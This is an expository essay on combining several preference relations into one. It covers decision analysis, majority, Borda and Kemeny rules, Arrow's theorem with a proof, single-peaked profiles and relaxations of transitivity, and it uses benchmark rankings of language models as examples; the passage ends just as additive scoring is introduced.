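# Combining the preferences of several stakeholders, values and scenarios into one preference relation

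## Alternatives, sources of preference and the relation to be built

Preference aggregation constructs a single preference relation over a set of alternatives from several relations that disagree. Social choice theorists study it because voters and committee members rank candidates differently. It arises in multiple-criteria decision making because, for example, the cheapest site for a factory is seldom the safest, and in decision theory because the best action may depend on which of several futures occurs.

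Decision analysts mostly do this work for somebody else. In *Aiding to Decide. Concepts and Issues*, Tsoukiàs describes a client, who asks for advice and may be a person, a committee or an organisation, and an analyst, who builds a formal model to give that advice. The analyst does not make the decision, and the client may not be about to make one either, but may only want to understand a situation or justify a position. When the advice depends on how the alternatives compare, though, the analyst needs one relation among them and usually starts with several.

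### Relations and their properties

Let A be the set of alternatives. A binary relation on A is a set of ordered pairs of members of A. The order within a pair matters. For example, if the relation "is a parent of" on a set of people contains (Ann, Ben), it cannot also contain (Ben, Ann).

In *Binary relations and preference modelling*, Bouyssou and Vincke (2007) imagine asking, for every ordered pair (a, b), whether a is at least as good as b. They allow only "yes" and "no" as answers, and the pairs that get a "yes" make up the preference relation. As they point out, this is a restriction. A person might reply "I don't know" or "yes, much better", and a plain binary relation cannot record either answer.

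Suppose a family is comparing three flats, a, b and c. They say yes to (a, b), yes to (b, a) and yes to (a, c), and no to (c, a), (b, c) and (c, b). Any two alternatives must stand in one of four positions, and the family's answers illustrate them:

- Between a and b the answer is yes in both directions, which is indifference.
- Between a and c it is yes in one direction only, which is strict preference for a over c. (Strict preference for c over a would be the mirror image, and counts as a separate position.)
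- Between b and c it is no in both directions, which is incomparability.

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because the family has no favourite in either case. If the family considers a and b equally good, it should prefer b once b's rent drops by a few euros. Even then, it may have no preference between b and c, because it finds those two flats incomparable.

Bouyssou and Vincke mention poor information, unfamiliar objects and conflicting considerations as reasons for leaving two alternatives uncompared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) classifies these gaps by what it would take to fill them. Sometimes a complete preference already exists, and more reflection would uncover it. Sometimes a person could fill the gap in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Other gaps may never be filled, because the advantages at stake have no common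 basis for comparison. In one of the entry's examples, a person cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

Three properties do most of the work in what follows.

A relation is reflexive if it contains (x, x) for every alternative x, meaning that each alternative is at least as good as itself. Few people dispute that preferences are reflexive, so the family's relation also contains (a, a), (b, b) and (c, c).

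A relation is complete if, for any two alternatives, it contains at least one of the two ordered pairs. The family's relation is incomplete because it contains neither (b, c) nor (c, b).

A relation is transitive if, whenever it contains (a, b) and (b, c), it also contains (a, c). The family's relation is not transitive either, because b is at least as good as a, and a is at least as good as c, but the pair (b, c) is missing.

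Adding (b, c) makes the relation complete and transitive. A relation with both properties is a weak order, which is a ranking that allows ties. Here, a and b tie for first place and c comes last. A weak order without ties is a total order.

Removing (b, a) from the family's original answers leaves a strictly preferred to each of the other two flats, while b and c remain incomparable. The result is a partial order, meaning that it is reflexive, transitive and free of ties between distinct alternatives, but need not be complete. It consists of the pairs shared by the rankings a, b, c and a, c, b. Bouyssou and Vincke cite the general result that every partial order on a finite set consists of the pairs shared by some finite collection of total orders.

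Requiring a weak order excludes most relations. Three alternatives allow 64 reflexive relations, since each of the six ordered pairs of distinct alternatives can be in or out. Of these, 27 are complete, and only 13 are both complete and transitive, as a weak order must be.

Economists commonly treat the weak order as the standard for rational preference, which is a strong assumption even for one person with one concern. Bouyssou and Vincke repeat Luce's 1956 example of 101 cups of coffee, identical except that the first contains no sugar, the second one grain, and so on up to a hundred grains. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, as a weak order requires, the drinker would also be indifferent between the unsweetened cup and the one with a hundred grains, which is implausible for anyone who likes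 sugar.

However, a recommendation does not always need a full ranking. To make a choice, one can select the alternatives to which no other is strictly preferred. The family's partial order is enough to single out flat a, even though it leaves open how b and c compare. Such a gap matters much more when the aim is to rank all the candidates in a competitive examination.

### Where the several relations come from

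According to *What is a decision problem?* (Colorni and Tsoukiàs, 2023 working paper, published in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2024), the relations an analyst has to combine come from the values that matter for the decision, the opinions of stakeholders, and the scenarios that may occur. Here, a source is anything that supplies one preference relation over A.

Values and stakeholders need little explanation. When a hospital hires nurses, age, specialisation and motivation are values, and the two managers who judge the applications are stakeholders. Scenarios are less obvious as a source of preferences, because the usual practice is to attach probabilities to them and compute an average. Colorni and Tsoukiàs show with a small case that the preferences can come first. Alice is thinking of submitting a paper to a very selective conference in a place that is expensive to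 reach. She can submit and buy her air ticket now, at her own risk, since she gets the money back only if the organisers accept the paper. She can submit and buy the ticket after acceptance, when the fare may have risen beyond her department's budget. Or she can stay at home. Her ranking depends on what happens:

- If the paper gets in and the later fare is within budget, buying now is best, waiting comes second and not submitting last.
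- If the paper gets in and the later fare is too high, buying now is still best, but not submitting beats waiting.
- If the organisers reject the paper, not submitting is best, waiting second and buying now worst.

These are three weak orders over the same three alternatives, and Alice has not yet mentioned a probability. Together they form a profile, which is the list of relations, one per source, that an aggregation rule takes as input.

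An alternative's profile should include only the attributes that could affect the client's decision. Colorni and Tsoukiàs propose testing each attribute by imagining two alternatives that differ only in that attribute and asking whether the client would ever decide between them on that basis. For example, a hospital that sorts incoming patients into departments may know their height and place of residence, but if only their symptoms could ever change the assignment, the profile should include only their symptoms.

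The profile also contains no weights. Colorni and Tsoukiàs derive relative importance from preferences instead of treating it as basic information, even though clients readily say, for example, that price is more important than comfort. If the sources in one group favour x over y, those in another group favour y over x, and the client, all things considered, favours x, the analyst can infer that the first group outweighs the second. In an earlier draft of the paper, they also give the practical reason that people tend to revise what they have said about importance once they see how it affects the comparison of actual alternatives.

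Most real problems mix the three kinds of source. Colorni and Tsoukiàs represent the mixtures as a cube whose dimensions are values, opinions and scenarios, each either single or multiple. Their earlier draft names all eight corners. With one value, one opinion and one scenario, the problem is plain optimisation, since there is only one relation and the analyst looks for its best elements. Several opinions alone make an agreement problem, several values alone a compromise problem, and several scenarios alone a robustness problem. Three more corners combine two of these, such as the "robust compromise" of a gambler who weighs the quality of horse and jockey under different kinds of weather. They call the last corner, with several values, opinions and scenarios, a "mess". An example is a committee whose members judge urban development projects by cost, sustainability and environmental impact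 while the region's economic future is uncertain.

We solve a problem by moving along the edges of the cube until only one relation is left, and each move is an aggregation. The hospital has two managers and three values, so it can take two routes. The managers can first agree on how the candidates compare on each value and then combine the values, or each manager can first reach an overall judgement and then they can reconcile their judgements. The two routes may give different results.

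The cube is a simplification, as Colorni and Tsoukiàs admit. A stakeholder's opinion may rest on several values and scenarios, and an assessment on one value, such as environmental impact, may combine the opinions of several experts. In general, therefore, preferences form a hierarchy of any depth and are aggregated from the bottom up.

They make the strong claim that "from a technical point of view the problem is the same" at each step in this hierarchy, whether the sources are values, opinions or scenarios. The problem is to construct one binary relation on A from several. Bouyssou and Vincke had already described a single aggregation problem for voters, criteria and experts in *Introduction to topics on preference modelling*. The claim concerns the form of the task, and whether the problems are alike in other respects is open to dispute.

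In the classical theory that Bouyssou and Vincke summarise, an aggregation rule turns every list of weak orders into another weak order. Colorni and Tsoukiàs require only that the relations be reflexive, so the overall relation may be incomplete or intransitive. The analyst may then need to do further work to obtain a ranking, for instance by finding an ordering as close to the overall relation as possible.

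### Five checks before any rule

Colorni and Tsoukiàs do not recommend a particular rule. They list what an analyst has to find out before applying one:

1. Can the analyst measure differences of preference, so that it makes sense to say, for a single source, that x is better than y by more than z is better than w?
2. Are these differences commensurable, meaning that one can compare an advantage on one source with an advantage on another?
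3. Does preferential independence hold, or do preferences on one source change with the levels of the others, as with a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish?
4. Are there explicit negative preferences, objections that amount to more than a lack of support, as when a nurse without training in oncology cannot work on the cancer ward whatever her other merits?
5. Which properties must the method and its result have, for example that the client can follow the reasoning, or that no stakeholder can gain by misreporting a preference?

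The first four questions have yes-or-no answers, and the fifth has a finite list of possible answers, so Colorni and Tsoukiàs conclude that the number of basic methods is also finite.

### An example with three alternatives

Take three alternatives, x, y and z, and three sources, with scores from 0 to 100 on each.

| | x | y | z | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 70 | 60 | 0 | x, y, z |
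| Source 2 | 0 | 100 | 55 | y, z, x |
| Source 3 | 65 | 60 | 70 | z, x, y |

The sources could be three members of a committee, three criteria such as cost, safety and noise, or three scenarios. All three relations are total orders. Without the pairs that match an alternative with itself, the relation for source 1 is {(x, y), (x, z), (y, z)}, for source 2 it is {(y, z), (y, x), (z, x)}, and for source 3 it is {(z, x), (z, y), (x, y)}. Each alternative comes first in one order, second in another and last in the third.

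The rankings are given, but it is uncertain what the scores mean beyond them. Bouyssou and Vincke explain that any weak order on a finite set can be represented by numbers, with higher numbers for better alternatives. Any other numbers in the same order represent it equally well, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 10, 1 describe the same ranking. Changing y's score on source 1 from 60 to 5 would leave every pair in the relation unchanged, but it would make y look almost as bad as z instead of almost as good as x. If the client has only ranked the alternatives, there is no reason to prefer either score, and the 10-point gap between x and y carries no information.

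The scores may also show how much better one alternative is than another, if they come from a measurement or from careful questioning about such differences. In that case, the step from z up to y on source 1 (60 points) is larger than the step from y up to x (10 points). Whether 10 points on source 1 are worth as much as 10 points on source 2 is a separate matter that needs its own evidence. The common range from 0 to 100 doesn't provide it, since anyone can stretch a scale to fit that range. The comparison of x and y depends on whether such evidence exists. Alternative x leads by 10 points on source 1 and by 5 on source 3, but trails by 100 on source 2. The rankings alone put x ahead on two sources out of three, but if points are comparable across sources, its deficit on source 2 is far larger than its two leads combined.

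An analyst can build the overall relation from these sources in four main ways. The first is to count support, placing x at least level with y when at least as many sources favour x over y as favour y over x. The second is to measure how much better one alternative is than another on each source, express these differences in a common unit and rank the alternatives by their totals. A more cautious method is to accept "x is at least as good as y" only when enough sources support it and none opposes it strongly enough to veto it. The result is called an outranking relation. The most cautious method is to keep only the comparisons that hold under every model compatible with the information from the sources, and leave the remaining pairs incomparable.

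## Counting how many sources support each comparison

People can usually say which of two flats is quieter and which is closer to work. They find it much harder to say how much quieter one flat is, in units an analyst could add up, and harder still to say how many minutes of travel a given amount of quiet is worth. If an analyst can reliably learn only rankings, the safest course is to use only rankings. Many sets of scores fit the same ranking, so an overall relation that depends on the scores may depend on numbers the analyst made up.

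According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the economist Kenneth Arrow thought that even if we could measure how strongly each person prefers one thing to another, the measurements would be of no use, because we could not say how strong a preference must be to make up for somebody else's opposite preference.

Counting also limits how much a large advantage on one source can affect the result. Munda (2011), in *Choosing Aggregation Rules for Composite Indicators*, discusses indices that merge several statistics into one ranking of countries or cities. He objects that when an index adds up scores, enough economic growth can offset any amount of environmental destruction. When an index counts, growth counts once in favour of the country that does better on it, whether the gap is one per cent or ten.

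Arrow and Raynaud (1986), in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*, applied social choice theory to industrial decisions with many alternatives and many conflicting criteria. They started from axioms, which are explicit conditions on the aggregation rule, because they thought this was the surest way to avoid introducing personal values unnoticed. According to Munda, their premise is that criteria are voters. If each criterion only ranks the alternatives, a table of criteria is mathematically the same as a table of ballots, so every theorem about elections also applies to criteria.

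Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, agree about the mathematics but warn against applying results about voting to multicriteria problems without allowing for the differences. Voters normally count equally, but a client may care more about safety than about noise. Analysts and clients also keep adding and dropping alternatives, while an election has a set list of candidates. And a client can often say how some of the alternatives compare overall, which is information that election officials don't have. Unequal importance is the easiest of these differences to handle. Marchant, in *From Social Choice to MCDA*, notes that in most methods doubling a criterion's weight has the same effect as listing the criterion twice. Theorems about equal votes therefore still apply, although they don't explain the weights themselves.

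### Majority, Borda and Kemeny

Majority comparison, which the Marquis de Condorcet studied in 1785, counts support for one pair of alternatives at a time. In the running example, sources 1 and 3 rank x above y, sources 1 and 2 rank y above z, and sources 2 and 3 rank z above x. Majority comparison therefore ranks x above y, y above z and z above x, each by two to one, which forms a cycle where every alternative loses to another.

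Jean-Charles de Borda's method, from 1781, adds up each alternative's ranks across all the sources (1 for the best, 2 for the next, and so on), and the alternative with the lowest sum wins. In the running example, each alternative comes first, second and third once, so every sum is 6 and all three alternatives tie.

John Kemeny's rule, from 1959, looks for the ranking nearest to those of the sources. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they order differently, and the rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance. Three alternatives have six possible rankings without ties:

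| Candidate ranking | Distance to source 1 | Distance to source 2 | Distance to source 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| y, z, x | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| z, x, y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| x, z, y | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| y, x, z | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| z, y, x | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Kemeny's rule ties the three rankings that the analyst started with.

No other way of counting can do better here. Replacing x by y, y by z and z by x throughout turns source 1's ranking into source 2's, source 2's into source 3's, and source 3's into source 1's, so the profile still contains the same three rankings. A rule that does not depend on which source holds which ranking, or on what the alternatives are called, therefore has to treat x, y and z alike. If it must return one weak order, that order is a three-way tie.

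With more sources the rules can give definite answers and disagree. Munda reproduces an example of Condorcet's with sixty sources and three alternatives:

| Number of sources | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 23 | a, b, c |
| 17 | b, c, a |
| 2 | b, a, c |
| 10 | c, a, b |
| 8 | c, b, a |

The majorities again form a cycle: a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25. Kemeny's rule ranks them b, c, a, which overrides only the narrowest of the three majorities. The Borda sums, where lower is better, are 111 for b, 122 for a and 127 for c, so Borda's rule also puts b first but puts a ahead of c.

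Majority comparison and Borda's rule can disagree even when there is no cycle. Bouyssou and colleagues imagine 100 voters and 26 candidates. 51 voters rank the candidates alphabetically, and the other 49 use the same order with a and z swapped. A majority prefers a to every other candidate, although 49 voters rank a last. Everybody ranks b second. The Borda sum, where lower is better, is 200 for b and 1,325 for a, so Borda's rule picks b as a compromise.

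Each rule has a theoretical defence. The defence of Kemeny's rule starts from Condorcet's idea, which the economist Peyton Young later made precise, that people disagree because they are fallible judges of one correct ranking. If each source gets each pair right with the same probability, above one half, and all these judgements are independent, Kemeny's ranking is the most likely to be correct. This model fairly describes engineers estimating which of several bridges is strongest, but it doesn't fit criteria such as cost, safety and noise, which are not estimates of the same fact.

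Young proved in 1974 that Borda's rule is the only method of choosing winners that satisfies four conditions. The method must treat all alternatives alike. With a single source, it must choose that source's favourites. If two groups of sources have winners in common, exactly those must win when the groups merge. If every pair of alternatives splits the sources evenly, all the alternatives must tie. Bouyssou and colleagues find the last condition the most questionable, because it would be just as reasonable to require a complete tie whenever the majorities form a cycle, and Borda's rule does not meet that requirement.

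### Two alternatives, and then three

When there are only two alternatives, the argument for majority comparison is about as strong as an argument for an aggregation rule can be. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule for choosing between two alternatives that satisfies three conditions:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which source holds which preference.
- Neutrality: it makes no difference which alternative is called a and which b.
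- Strict monotonicity: if a already wins or ties and one source changes its preference in a's favour, then a alone wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which implies that only the numbers of sources that favour a, favour b or are indifferent can matter. If as many favour a as favour b, swapping the two names leaves those numbers unchanged, so by neutrality the result is a tie. If indifferent sources then switch to a one at a time, strict monotonicity ensures that the first switch breaks the tie in favour of a and that later ones keep a ahead. Every case in which a has more supporters than b arises in this way, so a wins in all of them.

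With three or more alternatives, majority comparison of each pair may not produce a ranking. In 1953 David McGarvey proved that, for any list naming a winner for every pair of alternatives, some profile of rankings produces exactly that list by majority. The construction uses two sources for each pair. To make x beat y, one source ranks x first, y second and the remaining alternatives after them in some order. The other ranks the remaining alternatives in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both sources rank x above y but disagree about every other pair, so together they add two votes for x over y and cancel out everywhere else. With four alternatives there are six pairs, so twelve sources are enough to produce any pattern. An analyst who knows only that a relation came from majority comparison can therefore infer nothing about its structure except that it is complete.

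Bouyssou and colleagues cite a calculation that, with 25 voters and 11 candidates, there is about an even chance of a cycle that leaves no candidate beating all the others. It assumes that all rankings are equally likely, which they call questionable. Real criteria tend to be related, as price and quality are, which can make cycles rarer or more common.

Cycles also turn up in tests of language models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that records several metrics for 23 models on 57 academic subjects, and treats each metric as a voter. On formal logic, three of the models form exactly the pattern of the running example. GPT-4 is the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 is the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gives the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. A search through sets of three metrics found such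 a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This suggests that cycles are more than a curiosity, although the figure does not give the chance that any particular comparison is part of one, because a single cycle anywhere among the models was enough for a subject to count.

May thought that cycles of this kind arise within one person's preferences. Experimenters had found that people who compared options pair by pair often gave cyclic answers. In 1954 he explained this by supposing that a person prefers whichever option is better on more criteria.

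### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that some cleverer rule avoids the defects of all three. Arrow proved that, given a few conditions, none does. Suppose that there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of sources, at least two, each supplying a weak order. The conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible profile of weak orders.
- Transitivity: the overall relation is always a weak order.
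- Unanimity: if every source strictly prefers x to y, so does the overall relation.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the overall relation compares x and y depends only on how each source compares x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no source whose strict preferences the overall relation always follows.

No aggregation rule satisfies all five.

In their proof, Bouyssou and colleagues track which groups of sources can impose a comparison. A group is decisive for x over y if the overall relation ranks x strictly above y whenever every member of the group does. It is almost decisive for x over y if this holds at least when every source outside the group ranks y strictly above x.

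The first step is to show that a group that is almost decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Let G be almost decisive for x over y, and take any profile in which all members of G prefer x to z. Consider a second profile in which the members of G rank x first, y second and z third. The other sources put y above both x and z, and compare x with z as they did in the first profile. In the second profile, x is better than y overall because G is almost decisive for that pair. By unanimity, y is better than z, so by transitivity x is better than z. Every source compares x and z the same way in both profiles, so by independence x is also better than z in the first profile. The sources outside G could have held any view about x and z, so G is decisive for x over z.

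If the members of G rank z first, x second and y third, and everyone else ranks both z and y above x, a parallel argument shows that G is decisive for z over y. Repeating the two arguments shows that G is decisive for every ordered pair.

The second step is to show that a single source has such power. By unanimity, the group of all sources is decisive for every pair. Since the number of sources is finite, there must be a smallest group that is almost decisive for some pair. Call this group J, let the pair be x over y, and suppose that J has more than one member. Pick one of them, i, and consider this profile:

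| Sources | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| i | x, y, z |
| The rest of J | z, x, y |
| All sources outside J | y, z, x |

All of J ranks x above y and everyone else ranks y above x, so x is better than y overall. Only the members of J other than i rank z above y. If the overall relation also ranked z above y, independence would make those members almost decisive for z over y, which is impossible because they form a group smaller than J. The overall relation is complete, so y must be at least as good as z, and by transitivity x is better than z. But i is the only source that ranks x above z, so independence makes i alone almost decisive for x over z. This is also impossible if J has more than one member, because i alone would then be a group smaller than J. So J has only one member. That member is almost decisive for one pair, and therefore decisive for all pairs, which makes it a dictator.

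The three rankings in the table, from the running example, show how majority comparison avoids this conclusion. Sources 1 and 3 rank x over y, and sources 1 and 2 rank y over z. Transitivity would then require the rule to rank x over z, although only source 1 does. Majority comparison instead ranks z over x, as sources 2 and 3 do, which creates a cycle. It satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity. Borda's rule satisfies all of them except independence, and so does Kemeny's if a tie-breaking convention selects one ranking.

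Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that, if transitivity is not required, any rule that returns complete relations and satisfies the other four conditions will, for some profile, produce a cycle through all the alternatives. There is then no clear winner outside the cycle to recommend.

An analyst can escape the theorem by collecting strengths of preference as well as rankings, if those strengths are comparable across sources. An analyst who uses only rankings has to drop one of the five conditions. Few people want to drop unanimity or accept a dictator, so the remaining candidates to drop are unrestricted domain, transitivity and independence.

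### Restricting the profiles

Single-peaked profiles never produce majority cycles. A profile is single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged along a line so that each source has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears have to agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa bear ranks hot first, then warm, then cold. Mama bear ranks cold first, then warm, then hot. Baby bear ranks warm first, then hot, then cold. This profile is single-peaked because all three rankings fit the pattern when the options are arranged by temperature.

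Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority comparison always yields a ranking when an odd number of sources have single-peaked rankings. The top alternative is the favourite of the median source, the one with as many favourites to its left as to its right. Here the median source is Baby bear. Mama and Baby prefer warm to hot, and Papa and Baby prefer both warm and hot to cold, so the overall ranking is warm, hot, cold.

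With three alternatives, this works because the one in the middle of the line can never be any source's worst. In the running example, x, y and z are each the worst for some source, so none of them can go in the middle, and no arrangement makes the profile single-peaked.

With an even number of sources, majority ties can still be intransitive. Suppose one source ranks c, a, b and another ranks b, c, a. Both rankings are single-peaked along the line b, c, a. Majority comparison ties a with b and b with c, yet both sources prefer c to a. To resolve this, Hervé Moulin adds an artificial "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number of rankings odd.

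Single-peakedness is plausible when everyone cares about the same feature of the alternatives and disagrees only about how much of it is best, as may well happen when stakeholders argue over the size of a budget. We have less reason to expect it when the sources are different values, because ranking the alternatives by cost may give a different order from ranking them by safety. Bouyssou and colleagues add that an analyst cannot rule out an atypical voter in advance, and that a rule designed for profiles without such voters cannot process an atypical ballot.

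Single-peakedness is at least easy to test for once the rankings are in. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of language models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them (about 41 per cent) the metrics' rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. The condition is therefore common enough to be worth checking for, but it can't be assumed. With one set of three metrics, for example, the rankings were single-peaked for business ethics but not for abstract algebra.

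### Asking less of the overall relation

Transitivity may seem a better condition to relax, since the overall relation is meant to support a recommendation and doesn't have to describe how anyone thinks. A modest relaxation keeps strict preference transitive but lets indifference be intransitive, as it is for Luce's coffee drinker. Transitive strict preference still guarantees that some alternative is unbeaten.

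Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if the overall relation is still complete and Arrow's other conditions stay in place, every rule has an oligarchy. This is a group of sources that imposes its strict preference whenever its members agree, and each member can also block any strict preference that goes against its own.

Bouyssou and colleagues give an example in which four of six sources never affect the result, even though they have positive weights. The weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The rule puts x above y if the sources that prefer x have a total weight of more than 0.7, and otherwise declares a tie. The two heavy sources have a total weight of 0.8, so they can put x above y without the others. If either of them doesn't prefer x, the other five sources have a total weight of at most 0.6.

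A rule that treats all sources alike must include all of them in the oligarchy, so it prefers one alternative to another only when no source disagrees. In the running example, the sources are not unanimous about any pair, so x, y and z all tie. A smaller oligarchy gives more decisive results, but it does so by ignoring at least one source.

One can relax transitivity further and require only that strict preferences never form a cycle. With four sources and three alternatives, a rule that puts x above y when at least three sources prefer x meets this requirement. In a cycle, each of the three comparisons would lack the support of at most one source, so at least one of the four sources would support all three and have cyclic preferences itself, which a weak order rules out. Under this rule, no single source can block a preference that the other three share. With a fourth alternative w, however,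 the rankings w, x, y, z; x, y, z, w; y, z, w, x; and z, w, x, y produce a cycle in which every comparison has three supporters out of four. The required majority has to grow with the number of alternatives. In 1972 Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved that if one also wants a single source's change of mind to be able to break a tie, and there are at least four sources, some source will hold a veto.

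Letting the overall relation be incomplete does not by itself avoid Arrow's result either. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) replaces the requirement of a weak order with a weaker condition: if x is not strictly better than y, and y is not strictly better than z, then x is not strictly better than z. Together with Arrow's other conditions, this still implies a dictator, so a rule that leaves alternatives incomparable must also break the weaker condition to avoid one.

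A more radical proposal abandons transitivity and enlarges the set of alternatives. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) considers alternatives that can be mixed, such as ways of dividing a budget. In its example, 100 delegates choose among four budget proposals, and the majorities form a cycle among A, B and C. Under certain assumptions about how people compare mixtures, exactly one rule that treats all voters alike satisfies versions of Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions. The rule always finds a mixture that no other mixture beats, which in this case is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C. For the running example, the answer would be equal parts of x, y and z. The client can use that answer if x, y and z are budgets, but if they are sites for one factory, the client would have to accept a lottery among them.

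### Letting other alternatives matter

Borda's and Kemeny's rules preserve transitivity but violate independence. Bouyssou and colleagues give an example for Borda's rule. Two voters rank four candidates b, a, c, d, and a third ranks them a, c, d, b. The Borda sums are 5 for a, 6 for b, 8 for c and 11 for d, so a wins with the lowest sum. If c and d, the two lowest-placed candidates, then withdraw, the sums become 4 for b and 5 for a, and b wins even though no voter has changed their ranking of a and b.

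Arrow's condition concerns changes in the rankings of a fixed set of alternatives, though people often confuse it with a condition about withdrawing alternatives. Borda's rule violates Arrow's condition too. Let two voters rank c, a, b, d and a third rank a, b, d, c. Then a wins with a rank sum of 5, against 6 for c. If the third voter moves c up to second place, c's sum falls to 4 and c wins, even though all three voters still rank a and c in the same order relative to each other.

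In both examples Borda's rule treats the number of alternatives between a and its rival as a sign of how much better one is than the other. There is some justification for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how little anyone has written to justify independence, and reports Gerry Mackie's objection that the condition excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 US presidential election, for instance, the condition forbids using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot.

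In decision aiding, however, the number of alternatives between two others depends on who drew up the list. An analyst who starts with a and b, and adds c and d for completeness, changes the recommendation from b to a. Munda cites an example of Peter Fishburn's with seven sources, in which Borda's rule ranks four alternatives in the order a, b, c, d. Removing d, which came last, reverses the order of the other three to c, b, a.

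Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in benchmark data. They ranked fifteen language models on world history by their average rank in accuracy, speed and brevity, and then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all fifteen. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore lowered Claude-3-Opus by one place on speed but not GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 overtook Claude-3-Opus in the overall ranking. They found such changes in 44 of the 57 subjects.

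Kemeny's rule is steadier, because alternatives in consecutive places in its ranking keep their order when the others drop out. In Condorcet's example, where the ranking is b, c, a, removing a leaves b ahead of c. But b and a are not consecutive, so their order can change. Removing c puts a ahead of b, since a beats b by 33 to 27.

When the majorities form a cycle, this problem affects every rule that returns a ranking and follows the majority when only two alternatives are available. If such a rule ranks the alternatives in the running example x, y, z, then removing y moves z ahead of x, because two of the three sources prefer z to x. The other possible rankings fail in the same way.

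This also applies to Arrow and Raynaud's own procedure, although Munda says it fully satisfies independence. The procedure fills the ranking from the bottom. For each alternative, it finds the largest number of sources that support it against any one rival. It puts the alternative with the smallest such number last, removes it and repeats the process with the rest. In Condorcet's example the numbers are 33 for a, 42 for b and 35 for c, so a comes last, and the ranking is again b, c, a. If c is left out from the start, the procedure puts a ahead of b. It satisfies independence only in the limited sense that each step ignores the alternatives already placed.

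Two analysts who use the same rankings from the same sources, and no other information, can give opposite advice if they choose different rules. *Prudent ranking rules* (Lamboray, 2007) studies what Arrow and Raynaud called prudent orders, which are rankings that make the weakest majority margin among their comparisons as large as possible. In a separate article, Lamboray (2007) proved that for some sets of rankings, the only prudent order is the exact reverse of Borda's ranking.

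### When the sources are a few fixed values

Arrow required a rule to accept every profile, a condition called unrestricted domain, because whoever chooses the rule does not yet know what people will prefer. This reason may not carry over to values. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank given alternatives in only one way. If cost, safety and noise each fix one ranking of three sites, there is only one profile, and no reason to ask what the rule would do with others. Gordienko and colleagues likewise call unrestricted domain unreasonable for benchmarks, because metrics behave systematically and have known trade-offs.

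Hurley's point is strongest when the alternatives determine the rankings with certainty. But an analyst often chooses a method before the measurements are available and wants to know whether an error in them would change the result, which requires a rule that handles several profiles. In the benchmark data, a fixed metric can also rank the same models differently from one subject to the next. The analyst therefore has to prepare for more than one profile, but usually not for all of them. How many depends on what the analyst knows about the values in question.

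If there is only one profile, some of Arrow's conditions no longer serve their purpose. Independence compares what a rule does in different profiles, so it doesn't constrain a single one. Non-dictatorship becomes too strict, because a source whose ranking matches the overall relation may just have been on the winning side each time. Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem in 1976 that apply within a single profile. They replace independence with a neutrality condition, which requires the overall relation to treat two pairs alike if the sources divide over x and y exactly as they divide over z and w. A client can reasonably reject this condition, because cost and safety may divide in the same way over two pairs of sites even when the difference in safety is trivial for one pair and grave for the other.

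Rejecting unrestricted domain therefore removes the general impossibility but does not supply a ranking. The running example is a single profile, and its majorities still form a cycle. Because the profile is symmetric, any rule that treats all sources alike and all alternatives alike still produces a tie. To separate x, y and z, the analyst must either weight the sources unequally or use something other than their rankings. The scores are the obvious candidate, since counting votes leaves out the size of the lead behind each vote.

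## Measuring strength of preference and adding it up

In the running example, majority comparison ranks x above y by two sources to one. If the points are comparable, two very weak preferences have overridden one strong preference.

People usually consider how strongly they prefer one option to another, as well as how they rank them. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of a thirsty person on a hot day, who may slightly prefer iced tea to iced coffee but strongly prefers either to having no drink. A host who knows only that this person ranks tea first, coffee second and no drink last can't tell that running out of tea hardly matters but running out of both matters a lot.

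Another argument for adding scores is that it makes trade-offs explicit. Any rule that settles a conflict makes a trade-off, including a rule that only counts. When majority comparison ranks x above y, it may let leads of 10 and 5 points outweigh a deficit of 100, but nobody has to state or defend that trade-off. An analyst who adds scores has to write down how much of one advantage makes up for how much of another, so anybody who disagrees can propose a different number.

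### One formula for values, stakeholders and scenarios

The additive form gives each alternative a an overall score V(a):

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here v₁(a) is the score of a on source 1, w₁ is the weight of source 1, and so on for all n sources. Alternative a is at least as good as b overall if V(a) is at least as large as V(b). Numbers are always comparable and never form cycles, so the overall relation is a weak order. With a weight of 1 for each source, the running example gives:

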